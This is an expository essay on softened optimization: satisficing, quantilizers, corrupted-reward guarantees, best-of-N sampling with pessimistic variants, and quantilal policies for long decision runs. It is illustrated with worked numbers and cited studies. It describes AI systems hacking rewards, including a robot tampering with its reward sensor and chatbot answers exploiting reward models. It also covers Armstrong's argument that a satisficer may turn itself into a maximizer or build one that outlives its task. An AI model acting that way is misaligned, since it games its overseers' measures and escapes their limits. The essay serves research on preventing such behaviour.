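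Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, and that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position might need to examine fewer than 100 of them. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he added that the threshold, or aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Writers on AI still use satisficing to save effort. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends judging AI agents by whether their decisions are reasonable given limited information, computing power and time.

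None of this deals with a wrong objective, because the seller wants money and the offers are in money. Simon knew about proxies, though. In the 1930s he watched two officials in Milwaukee argue over the playground budget, although they seemed to agree on the goals. Neither could measure how spending served those goals, so one judged playgrounds as green space and the other as places for supervised play. Simon regarded measurable subgoals, like satisficing, as a way to make hard decisions manageable. He did not offer satisficing as a cure for the errors those subgoals introduce.

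### Which acceptable option?

If any option reaches a threshold t on the proxy, the proxy's top option does too. A rule that only requires a score of at least t therefore allows any choice a maximizer might make. Whether the rule protects against a bad proxy depends on how the chooser picks among the acceptable options.

In the game with 100 actions scoring up to 1.00 and hidden costs of 5 in total, a threshold of 0.69 leaves 32 acceptable actions.

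| How the chooser picks among the 32 | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Highest score | −4.00 |
| Lowest acceptable score | −4.31 |
| First on a list that the opponent knows | −4.31 to −4.00 |
| At random, with equal chances | 0.689 |

Simon's stopping rule gives the same protection as the last row if the chooser examines the actions in random order. Someone who draws candidates from a base distribution and takes the first acceptable one is running a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a candidate passes. A planner that examines the most promising options first does not get this protection. The threshold also has to be low enough. At a threshold of 0.99, only two actions pass, and a random choice between them guarantees −1.505.

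A threshold doesn't stop a learning program from favouring inflated scores either. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a program that values each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the threshold. Suppose two actions pay 0.4 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second has a positive value, so the program settles on it. With a threshold of 0.8, both values are negative and trying an action more often lowers its value, so the program keeps switching. The formula implies that it tries the better action about two thirds of the time. If a faulty sensor reported a reward of 1 for a worthless third action, that action would have the largest surplus over the threshold, and the program would tend to favour it.

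### When only a few scores are wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a guarantee for choosing at random among acceptable options. The paper studies a program that moves between states, such as places in a house, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a cleaning robot's sensor and produce the maximum observed reward.

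Suppose at most k states are corrupt, and the program chooses uniformly among the M states with an observed reward of at least d. At least M − k of them really are worth d or more, and the rest are worth at least 0. The expected true reward is therefore at least

d(1 − k/M).

With k = 5, M = 50 and d = 0.8, this is 0.8 × 45/50 = 0.72. A program that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get 0, because that state may be corrupt.

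A higher threshold raises d but lowers M. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any d, at most a fraction d of the N states have a true reward below d. The best threshold is then 1 − √(k/N), which gives a guarantee of (1 − √(k/N))². With 250 states and five corrupt ones, the threshold is 0.86 and the guarantee is 0.74. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is 0.94.

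The result also assumes that the program can visit every state and then stay in the one it chooses, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely possible in practice. It needs the limit on corruption too, because without one, any set of observations fits two worlds, one in which a state's true reward is r and one in which it is 1 − r. A program that does well in one world does badly in the other, so no program can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst program.

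Reasoning more carefully about the rewards does not remove the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian program that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. If it cannot learn which states are corrupt, it generally settles on one state. In the worst case that state is corrupt, and the program's regret can be almost as large as possible. If corrupt states were instead scattered at random, randomizing would gain nothing.

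The result also depends on what the program randomizes over. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, and one action leads to a sound state worth 0.95. A softmax over actions ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, while a fair draw between the two states has an expected value of 0.475. The same problem arises with longer plans, since hundreds of plans may get their reward from one corrupt state. The general version of the rule therefore groups plans by the states that supply their reward, with no state shared between groups.

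Everitt and colleagues tested the rule on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows average true rewards over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns to maximize observed reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Draw, d = 0.2 | Draw, d = 0.5 | Draw, d = 0.8 | Value from the formula |
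|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The random draw did much better than Q-learning and softmax in almost every setting. All three thresholds accept exactly the same tiles, so their results should have matched, but with one goal tile they differed by far more than chance can explain. The observed rewards show that most runs with the higher thresholds ended on the corrupt tile, so the program evidently did not choose evenly between the two acceptable tiles. Even when the program worked as intended, a typical run earned either about 0.9 or almost nothing.

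More information can make the random draw unnecessary. If the program can check a state's reward from more than 2k other states, and at most k of those give false readings, a majority vote gives the true reward. With five corrupt states, eleven readings are enough. The robot could also check whether it should be standing in the shower by asking a person in the kitchen.

### Choosing the target before the error

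Robust satisficing means setting a value that would be good enough, then choosing the option that can tolerate the most error and still reach it. Minimax instead takes a limit on the error as given and selects the option with the best guaranteed value within that limit. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice for people who cannot assign probabilities to outcomes.

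Suppose a charity is choosing among three programmes. The estimated benefits may be too high, and some are more sensitive to error than others.

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Loss per unit of error | Error tolerated, target 50 | Error tolerated, target 55 | Error tolerated, target 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Misses the target |

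The charity should choose C for a target of 50, B for 55 and A for 70. Minimax can lead to the same choices. For example, if the charity fixes the error at 1.25, B has the best worst case, at exactly 55. But minimax requires the charity to say how wrong its estimates might be, and it may find it easier to say what benefit would justify its spending. With a target, it still has to judge how errors affect each programme, and a target that is too high favours the most fragile one.

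*Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) uses a related criterion. Among the options that meet the target if the estimated model is correct, it chooses the one whose shortfall grows most slowly as the truth moves away from that model. If the error has no upper limit, this criterion selects C for a target of 55, because C's shortfall is never more than five per unit of error. B would stay above the target up to a larger error, but would then fall much faster.

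The game with 100 actions shows when robust satisficing leads to a random draw. Suppose the chooser wants an expected true value of at least τ and doesn't know the total hidden cost H. If the opponent puts all of H on one of n equally likely actions, the draw still reaches the target as long as

H ≤ Σ (s − τ), summed over the n actions.

Adding an action to the draw raises the total hidden cost the rule can tolerate if the action scores above the target, and lowers it if the action scores below. The most robust rule is therefore to draw evenly from every action that scores above the target. With a target of 0.5, those are the top 50 actions, and the rule tolerates a total hidden cost of 12.75, compared with 0.5 for always taking the top action. Satisficing protects against a bad proxy here only because the chooser draws evenly from all the acceptable actions.

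### Aiming for a target in expectation

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators design agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. According to *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, the simplest such goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total, for at most one euro each.

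The agent adjusts its aspiration as it learns more about its situation. Suppose its aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit on average, and the market it is about to visit is equally likely to have 20 pieces or eight. It can buy at most 14 on average, so its target is 10/14 of the maximum. It keeps this proportion at either market, aiming for 14.3 pieces at the large one and 5.7 at the small one, which average ten. If no single action meets the target exactly, the agent randomizes. For example, it can average ten pieces by choosing a pack of 4 with probability 1/4 and a pack of 12 with probability 3/4. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any feasible aspiration, given a correct model of the environment.

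A system that aims for an expected total of 1,000 paperclips gains nothing from extra certainty, so it avoids the problem that Taylor and colleagues saw in a target of 1,000 paperclips. Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions.

But the proof covers the measured quantities, not the true objective. A shopping agent that stole ten apples would also meet its aspiration, because theft costs nothing. An expected total of ten also permits a coin toss between no fruit and 20 pieces. Aiming for a moderate score helps if the proxy's worst errors are at extreme scores, but not if the error is at the target score. The agent randomizes to hit the right average, not to spread the risk of hidden harms.

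### Building a maximizer to meet the target

Stuart Armstrong (2011) raised a different objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer of some quantity achieves at least as high an expected value of that quantity as an otherwise identical satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite itself could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximizer, which may be easier than devising a complicated plan. It could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the target is met.

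Some of the disagreement in the comments under Armstrong's post comes from two meanings of "satisficer". One kind of agent maximizes expected utility capped at, for example, nine paperclips, so it still gains from being more certain of reaching nine. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine, so it would accept a 90% chance of ten or, as one commenter pointed out, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹.

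Another commenter gave an example in which a satisficer meets her target by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected prize is only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, her expected prize is nine. However, she doesn't have to become a maximizer, because she could plan in advance to refuse the nine. The example also sets her target at the highest expected prize available, so any rule that meets it has to maximize. With a target of 8.5, she could have remained a satisficer.

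Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer this to other acceptable plans. Putting an upper limit on the target can rule out some kinds of maximizer. An agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11 would not give control to a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot. It might still build a maximizer of something else, such as the probability of landing in that range.

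According to MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. A quantilizer can delegate at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does. The same limit applies to a satisficer that draws plans from that distribution until one passes the threshold, where q is the probability that a plan passes.

| Probability of delegating under the base distribution | Probability of passing the threshold | Largest probability of delegating |
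|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 20% | 5 in a million |
| One in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

The reply works in the first row because many ordinary plans are good enough. In the second row, the target is so high that hardly any plan reaches it without a maximizer, but a lower target would solve this. In the third row, one ordinary plan in twenty already delegates. A lower target helps less, because the probability of delegating can still be 5% even if every plan passes.

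The reply also depends on what counts as delegating. If the base distribution covers short pieces of code, an ordinary-looking piece may start a maximizer, and the designer may greatly underestimate how often the base distribution delegates. Everitt and colleagues are more optimistic about a similar danger, tampering with a reward sensor. They suggest that tampering may take a long, deliberate sequence of actions, so few plans would do it. A random draw would then usually avoid it, provided enough plans that don't tamper also pass the threshold.

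## Does drawing more candidates help or harm?

In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot generates N answers to a prompt and shows the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's output after training. It needs no extra training and works with almost any model, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It is a softened maximizer because it picks the highest-scoring answer from only N randomly drawn ones.

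In Gans's chatbot example, the proxy ranks C first, A second and B last, although A is the best answer and C is the worst. Best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ. It returns B only if every draw is B.

| N | Probability of C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.403 |

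As with tuning, drawing more candidates helps at first because it makes B unlikely, but eventually does harm because it makes C likely. As N grows, best-of-N approaches plain maximization over everything the base model can produce.

### A cap that rises with N

Best-of-N can return an answer only if the model draws it, and the probability of drawing it at least once in N attempts is at most N times its base probability. The density ratio of best-of-N to the base model is therefore at most N, so its expected hidden cost is at most N times the base model's. A quantilizer has the same bound with 1/q in place of N.

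For the same cap, though, a quantilizer gets a higher proxy score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-10 has a mean score of 0.91, while a draw from the top tenth has a mean of 0.95. A quantilizer could match best-of-10's mean score with a cap of only 5.5. In the game with 100 actions and a mean hidden cost of 0.05, best-of-N does best at N = 4, where it guarantees 0.61. The best quantilizer guarantees 0.69, and best-of-100 guarantees −2.18. However, a quantilizer needs more than N draws to locate its cutoff accurately.

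### Coverage and reward error

Huang and colleagues ask how good an answer any method can find for a given prompt if it can only sample from the base model and look up each answer's probability and proxy score. If true values and proxy scores both lie between 0 and 1, the result depends on two quantities.

The reward error ε is the root mean squared difference between the proxy and the true value over the base model's answers. The coverage C compares the base model with a better policy that we would like to match. It is the average density ratio of the better policy to the base model, taken over the better policy's answers, so a higher C means worse coverage. For example, if the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only the correct answers makes each of them 10 times as likely, so C is 10.

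Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N against the better policy is at most

C/N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that the N draws contain nothing good enough. The second is the loss from trusting the proxy. Because density ratios are capped at N, their mean square is at most N, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected error to ε√N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound behaves as follows.

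| N | C/N | ε√N | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near N = 160. At N = 10,000 it covers the whole range of values and so guarantees nothing. The best rate that any method can achieve, however much computing power it uses, is about ε√C, or 0.03 in this example. (The proof assumes a coverage of at least 16 and includes a factor of one quarter, so 0.03 only illustrates the rate.)

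Regret can rise as more candidates are drawn, although a rising upper bound alone does not prove that it does. Suppose nearly every answer is worth 1, and the proxy scores these answers almost perfectly. One answer in 10,000 is worth 0 but scores slightly higher than all the others. The reward error is 0.01. A single draw returns a bad answer 0.01% of the time, while best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

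Huang and colleagues prove that problems of this kind exist for every sufficiently large N, with regret of at least about ε√N. They also prove that for any N, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has regret of at least about ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.05, several times larger than ε. Tuning N therefore cannot always achieve the best possible rate.

Best-of-N does better when the better policy's largest density ratio is small, not just its average. The first term of the bound then falls to exp(−N/C), where C is now the largest ratio. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, 46 draws give a bound of about 0.08. Tasks with right and wrong answers satisfy this condition because the policy that keeps only the correct answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor. If a perfect checker replaces the proxy, ε is zero and extra draws can only help. A model that is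 right 10% of the time then has only a 0.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

### A rule that more draws cannot spoil

In best-of-N, the number of draws controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it optimizes the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty of strength β.

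1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which max(0, s − t)/β, averaged over the N scores s, equals 1.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, s − t)/β. This is the density ratio that the rule aims for.
4. Go through a set of N draws in order and accept each answer with probability w/M, where M = (1 − t)/β is the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first answer accepted.
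5. If no answer passes, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose five answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.6, and the weights are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. M is 4, so the algorithm accepts the first answer with probability 75% and the second with probability 50%. Best-of-5 would always return the first. With β = 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.16 and the algorithm could return any of the five answers.

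Drawing more candidates does not weaken the protection, because the target weights depend on β and not on N. As N grows, the algorithm estimates t more accurately and is more likely to accept a candidate, but the largest density ratio stays near 1/β. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, nearly all the scores are equal, so every answer has a weight close to 1 and the algorithm returns the bad answer in about one of every 10,000 runs, however many answers it draws. Simulating a softmax policy in the same way could take about exp(1/β) draws instead of 1/β, because a KL penalty allows much larger density ratios.

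Ignoring constants again, the regret is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the best achievable rate. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this takes roughly 300 draws, about twice as many as best-of-N needs at its best setting. The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so results that start above it can still get worse as N grows, but they cannot fall below it.

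### Tests with 8,192 draws

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers per question from each of several small language models and scored them with four reward models. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, with N = 8,192. The reward models run from the smallest, OASST, to the largest, ArmoRM.

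| Language model and task | Rule | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Best-of-N | −6 | +4 | +12 | +13 |
| | Pessimistic | +1 | +6 | +12 | +12 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Best-of-N | −12 | +22 | +58 | +64 |
| | Pessimistic | +4 | +25 | +57 | +53 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | Best-of-N | −20 | +47 | +133 | +102 |
| | Pessimistic | +10 | +46 | +130 | +91 |

With OASST, best-of-N was worse than a single draw in nine of the eleven combinations of language model and task that Huang and colleagues report. The pessimistic rule was worse than a single draw in three, and never by more than about 2%. With ArmoRM, best-of-N often won. For one GSM8K problem, they found that ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every wrong one, so best-of-N would always pick a correct answer if N were large enough. A guarantee based on mean squared error cannot reflect this, because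 it is derived for the case where the errors fall where they do the most damage.

The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N fixed. When they also tuned N, the two rules performed similarly. They suspect this is because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, the case where their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this.

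### Tuning N

Best-of-N can therefore do well if the designer stops at the right N. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, established the usual method for finding that N. A "gold" reward model stands in for the true objective. Researchers train a proxy on its preferences, then measure how the gold score changes as they optimize the proxy harder.

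*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up to study three rules, each with its own setting to tune.

- Best-of-N, where the designer tunes N.
- Soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and then picks one of them with softmax weights, exp(score/λ). A small λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a large λ gives a nearly even choice among the draws.
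- Best-of-Poisson, which first draws N itself at random, as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. If scores are spread evenly, the result is almost identical to a softmax over all possible answers, with a KL gap of at most 0.007 between them.

The tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true value.

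This works best if there is only one such setting. The expected true value changes direction at most once as N grows, provided that true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state that there is at most one change as N grows for any bounded true reward, but without that condition there can be more. Suppose answers are worth 0 in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The expected true value is then 0.93 for best-of-6, 0.06 for best-of-500, and almost 1 for best-of-100,000. A method that searches for a turning point could stop at the trough or at the lower peak.

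In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy exactly right except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When the top 5% were wrong, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. In another experiment, they trained very small reward models on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In cases where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning any of the three rules reached the peak. When the proxy and gold scores conflicted throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy.

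Softening helps less when one setting must handle several kinds of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft best-of-N to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates per decision, no single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error. Softening improved results modestly.

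### Which answers have the longer tail?

For questions with right and wrong answers, the outcome depends on whether the highest score among the correct draws beats the highest among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with means μ₁ for correct answers and μ₂ for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

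N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the threshold is about 3,000 draws. If the second standard deviation is 2 instead, the threshold is about 7. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether 1,000 draws are safe.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. In about 71% of pairs, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers' scores varied more, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as more answers are drawn. The table shows accuracy with one of their reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The last two rows cover only problems they selected because drawing more answers lowered accuracy.

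| | N = 32 | N = 512 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Problems where more draws do harm | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| The same problems, with early stopping | 15.7% | 16.3% | 8.6% |

Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws, while accuracy on the selected problems had collapsed. A designer who looked only at the average would see no reason to stop. The early-stopping rule fits two bell curves to each problem's scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops once N passes the estimated crossover. It needs no labels, and with this reward model it cut sampling by 28% with almost no loss in overall accuracy. But it recovers only part of the loss on the selected problems, and it can mislead when wrong answers score higher on average, as they did in 11% of cases.

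*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also adapts the rule to the shape of the score distribution. It shows that searching hard for an outstanding answer is better suited to light-tailed scores, while more caution is needed when the scores are heavy-tailed. Its method therefore adjusts the strength of the penalty to the tail.

Another approach is to lower the scores of suspicious answers before choosing one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that the chi-squared rule treats all unusual answers alike and so passes over good ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a penalty from its score. Carey warned against maximizing a proxy plus a bonus for normal behaviour because this picks a single action. This method still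 chooses among N random draws, so the density ratio is still at most N.

Using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading that accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy ended at 11.0% with the combined score, and at 22.1% when choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model. Some of the gain from the penalty may come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues examine, the penalty demotes a long, wrong answer that also lacks the required final line.

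Both studies used models well behind the best of 2026. Yano and colleagues scored answers from a 2024 dataset, and the Llama model also dates from 2024. Stronger language models should improve coverage, and better reward models should reduce error. Both changes would move the turning point to a larger N. The results do not show how far it would move, or whether stronger language models would also get inflated scores in more ways.

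### Unknown error and unknown coverage

To choose N or β from the theory, a designer needs to know ε and C for the given prompt. The reward error is hard to measure when it comes from rare answers. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, a designer who checks 1,000 ordinary answers will miss the bad one about 90% of the time. The measured error will then be close to zero, and any N will seem safe.

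Coverage limits what even a perfectly tuned method can do. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and with ε = 0.01 the best achievable rate is ε√C = 1, which is the whole range of values. Coverage also varies from prompt to prompt, so an N that suits an easy question may be far too small or too large for a hard one. Measuring coverage for the hard question would take tens of thousands of checked answers, which would probably already include a correct one.

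## Do the guarantees survive a long run of decisions?

A quantilizer's protection can vanish within ten decisions. Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller every hour, drawing each dose from the top tenth of the doses that nurses usually give, ranked by expected pain relief. One such dose is safe, but ten in a row are fatal. If nurses' doses vary independently from hour to hour, nurses would give ten in a row about once in ten billion ten-hour shifts, while the pump does so in every shift.

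The quantilizer's cap keeps any dose from being more than 10 times as likely in a single draw as it is under the base distribution. But the density ratios of independent draws multiply, so over ten draws the ratio for a whole sequence can reach 10¹⁰, and the cost bound grows by the same factor.

### One draw or ten

The designer can keep the ratio at 10 by having the software draw only once per shift. The software ranks ten-hour sequences of decisions by their total pain relief, picks one at random from the best tenth, and follows it for the whole shift. The fatal sequence then occurs at most once in a billion shifts. If the patient's condition may change during the shift, the software has to draw a whole policy, which specifies how to respond to each change.

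The other option is to draw every hour but more cautiously. The total ratio is (1/q)¹⁰, so keeping it at 10 requires q = 10^(−1/10), or about 0.79. If the scores of single doses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Largest ratio over ten doses | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the nurses | 1 | 5.0 |
| Top 79%, every hour | 10 | 6.0 |
| One draw from the top tenth of shifts | 10 | 6.6 |
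| Top tenth, every hour | 10¹⁰ | 9.5 |

The single draw is a quantilizer over shifts, so no rule with a total ratio of 10 scores higher. But its advantage over imitating the nurses shrinks as the run gets longer, because the average of many doses varies little from one run to the next, and the best tenth of long runs is barely better than a typical run. Over 1,000 doses, the single draw averages 0.516 per dose, compared with 0.5 for the nurses.

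The other limits on a softened rule also wear out. Over independent steps, KL divergences add up, and 1 + χ² multiplies.

### Costs that add up

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor also studied a special case in which they do well, a series of separate games where the total hidden cost is the sum of a cost from each game. If k₁, k₂ and so on are the mean hidden costs under the base distribution, the single-choice bound applies to each game, and

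expected total hidden cost ≤ k₁/q + k₂/q + … = (k₁ + k₂ + …)/q.

In that case, ten draws from the top tenth multiply the total hidden harm by at most 10, instead of 10¹⁰, and the chooser keeps the expected score of 9.5.

The chooser can even optimize harder, with a smaller q, when a fixed total cost K covers more games. The opponent does the most damage by putting all of K into the game with the largest density ratio, so the chooser should use the same q in every game. With n games and evenly spread scores, the best q is √(2K/n). For K = 0.05, this is 0.32 for one game and 0.1 for ten.

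Additive costs are plausible for a series of unrelated dinners, where one bad meal does not make the next one worse. They are implausible for the painkiller, or for a series of small trades that together corner a market, because the harm comes from the combination.

### Counting visits instead of actions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a long run of connected choices. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor λ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

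The expected discounted reward depends only on how often the agent visits each state. Define the visit frequency of state s under policy π as

Z_π(s) = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ × (probability of being in s at step n), summed over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

These frequencies sum to 1, and the average reward is Σ Z_π(s) R(s). If the hidden cost also depends only on the state, we can repeat the quantilizer's argument with visit frequencies in place of action probabilities. Let k be the mean hidden cost under the base policy's visits, and let r be the largest ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's. The expected hidden cost is then at most rk, so the policy guarantees

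Σ Z_π(s) R(s) − rk.

A policy that maximizes this quantity is called quantilal.

Suppose a robot makes one delivery after another. Human couriers took an alley on 10% of trips, the main road on 40% and a ring road on 50%. The proxy scores for these routes are 10, 8 and 5, respectively, and the mean hidden harm per trip is 0.5.

| Policy | Proxy score | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
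| Always the alley | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Always the main road | 8 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| Always the ring road | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Copy the couriers | 6.7 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Alley 20%, main road 80% | 8.4 | 2 | 7.4 |

The last policy is quantilal, and no policy that always takes the same route matches it. But a robot that can count could get the same visit frequencies without randomness by taking the alley on every fifth trip. The random draw replaces memory here, as it does for Icard's driver at the 35 stop signs.

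There is always a stationary quantilal policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. For any policy that uses the full history, we can compute the proportion of the time it takes each action in each state, with the same discounting. A stationary policy that uses those proportions as its probabilities has the same discounted visit frequencies, and so the same guarantee.

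In general, a quantilal policy is not a draw from some top fraction of states, because the agent cannot visit states in any proportions it likes. If one alley trip in ten ends at the repair shop, the robot has to accept both or neither. We can still find the policy by linear programming. Let z(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s taking action a. The program maximizes Σ z(s, a) R(s) − rk under two conditions:

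- The agent is in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. With T(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, this means Σ z(s, a) over actions = (1 − λ) × (probability of starting in s) + λ Σ z(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′).
- It visits no state more than r times as often as the base policy does.

Dividing z(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as it does for ordinary planning. If the base policy is stationary, the guaranteed average value converges as λ approaches 1, so a long run does not by itself remove the guarantee.

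The guarantee depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the pump's model records only the patient's current pain, ten high doses look like ten visits to harmless states. Adding a counter for consecutive high doses makes the overdose a separate state. Nurses almost never reach that state, so the limit then rules out frequent overdoses. But the designer has to know that doses accumulate to include the counter.

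### What nature can see and when it chooses

When the rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process are known, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the chooser never needs to randomize. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) cites this standard result. In a robust Markov decision process, the chooser does not know the rewards and transition probabilities exactly and judges each policy by its worst case. Whether randomizing helps then depends on when nature chooses them and how those choices are connected.

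Suppose the ship's captain makes the same crossing on ten days. As before, the captain loses 10 hours on the northern route in a northern storm and none in a southern one, 2 hours on the southern route in a northern storm and 8 in a southern one, and 6 hours on the canal in either storm.

| When nature places the storm | Best policy | Guaranteed total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Each day, after seeing the captain's route | Always the canal | 60 hours |
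| Each day, before the captain's draw | North with probability 3/8, south with 5/8 | 50 hours |
| Once for all ten days | South on day one, then whichever route avoids the storm | 20 hours |

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, study the situation in the first row, where nature reacts to each action. They prove that under suitable conditions both the decision maker and nature have optimal deterministic policies.

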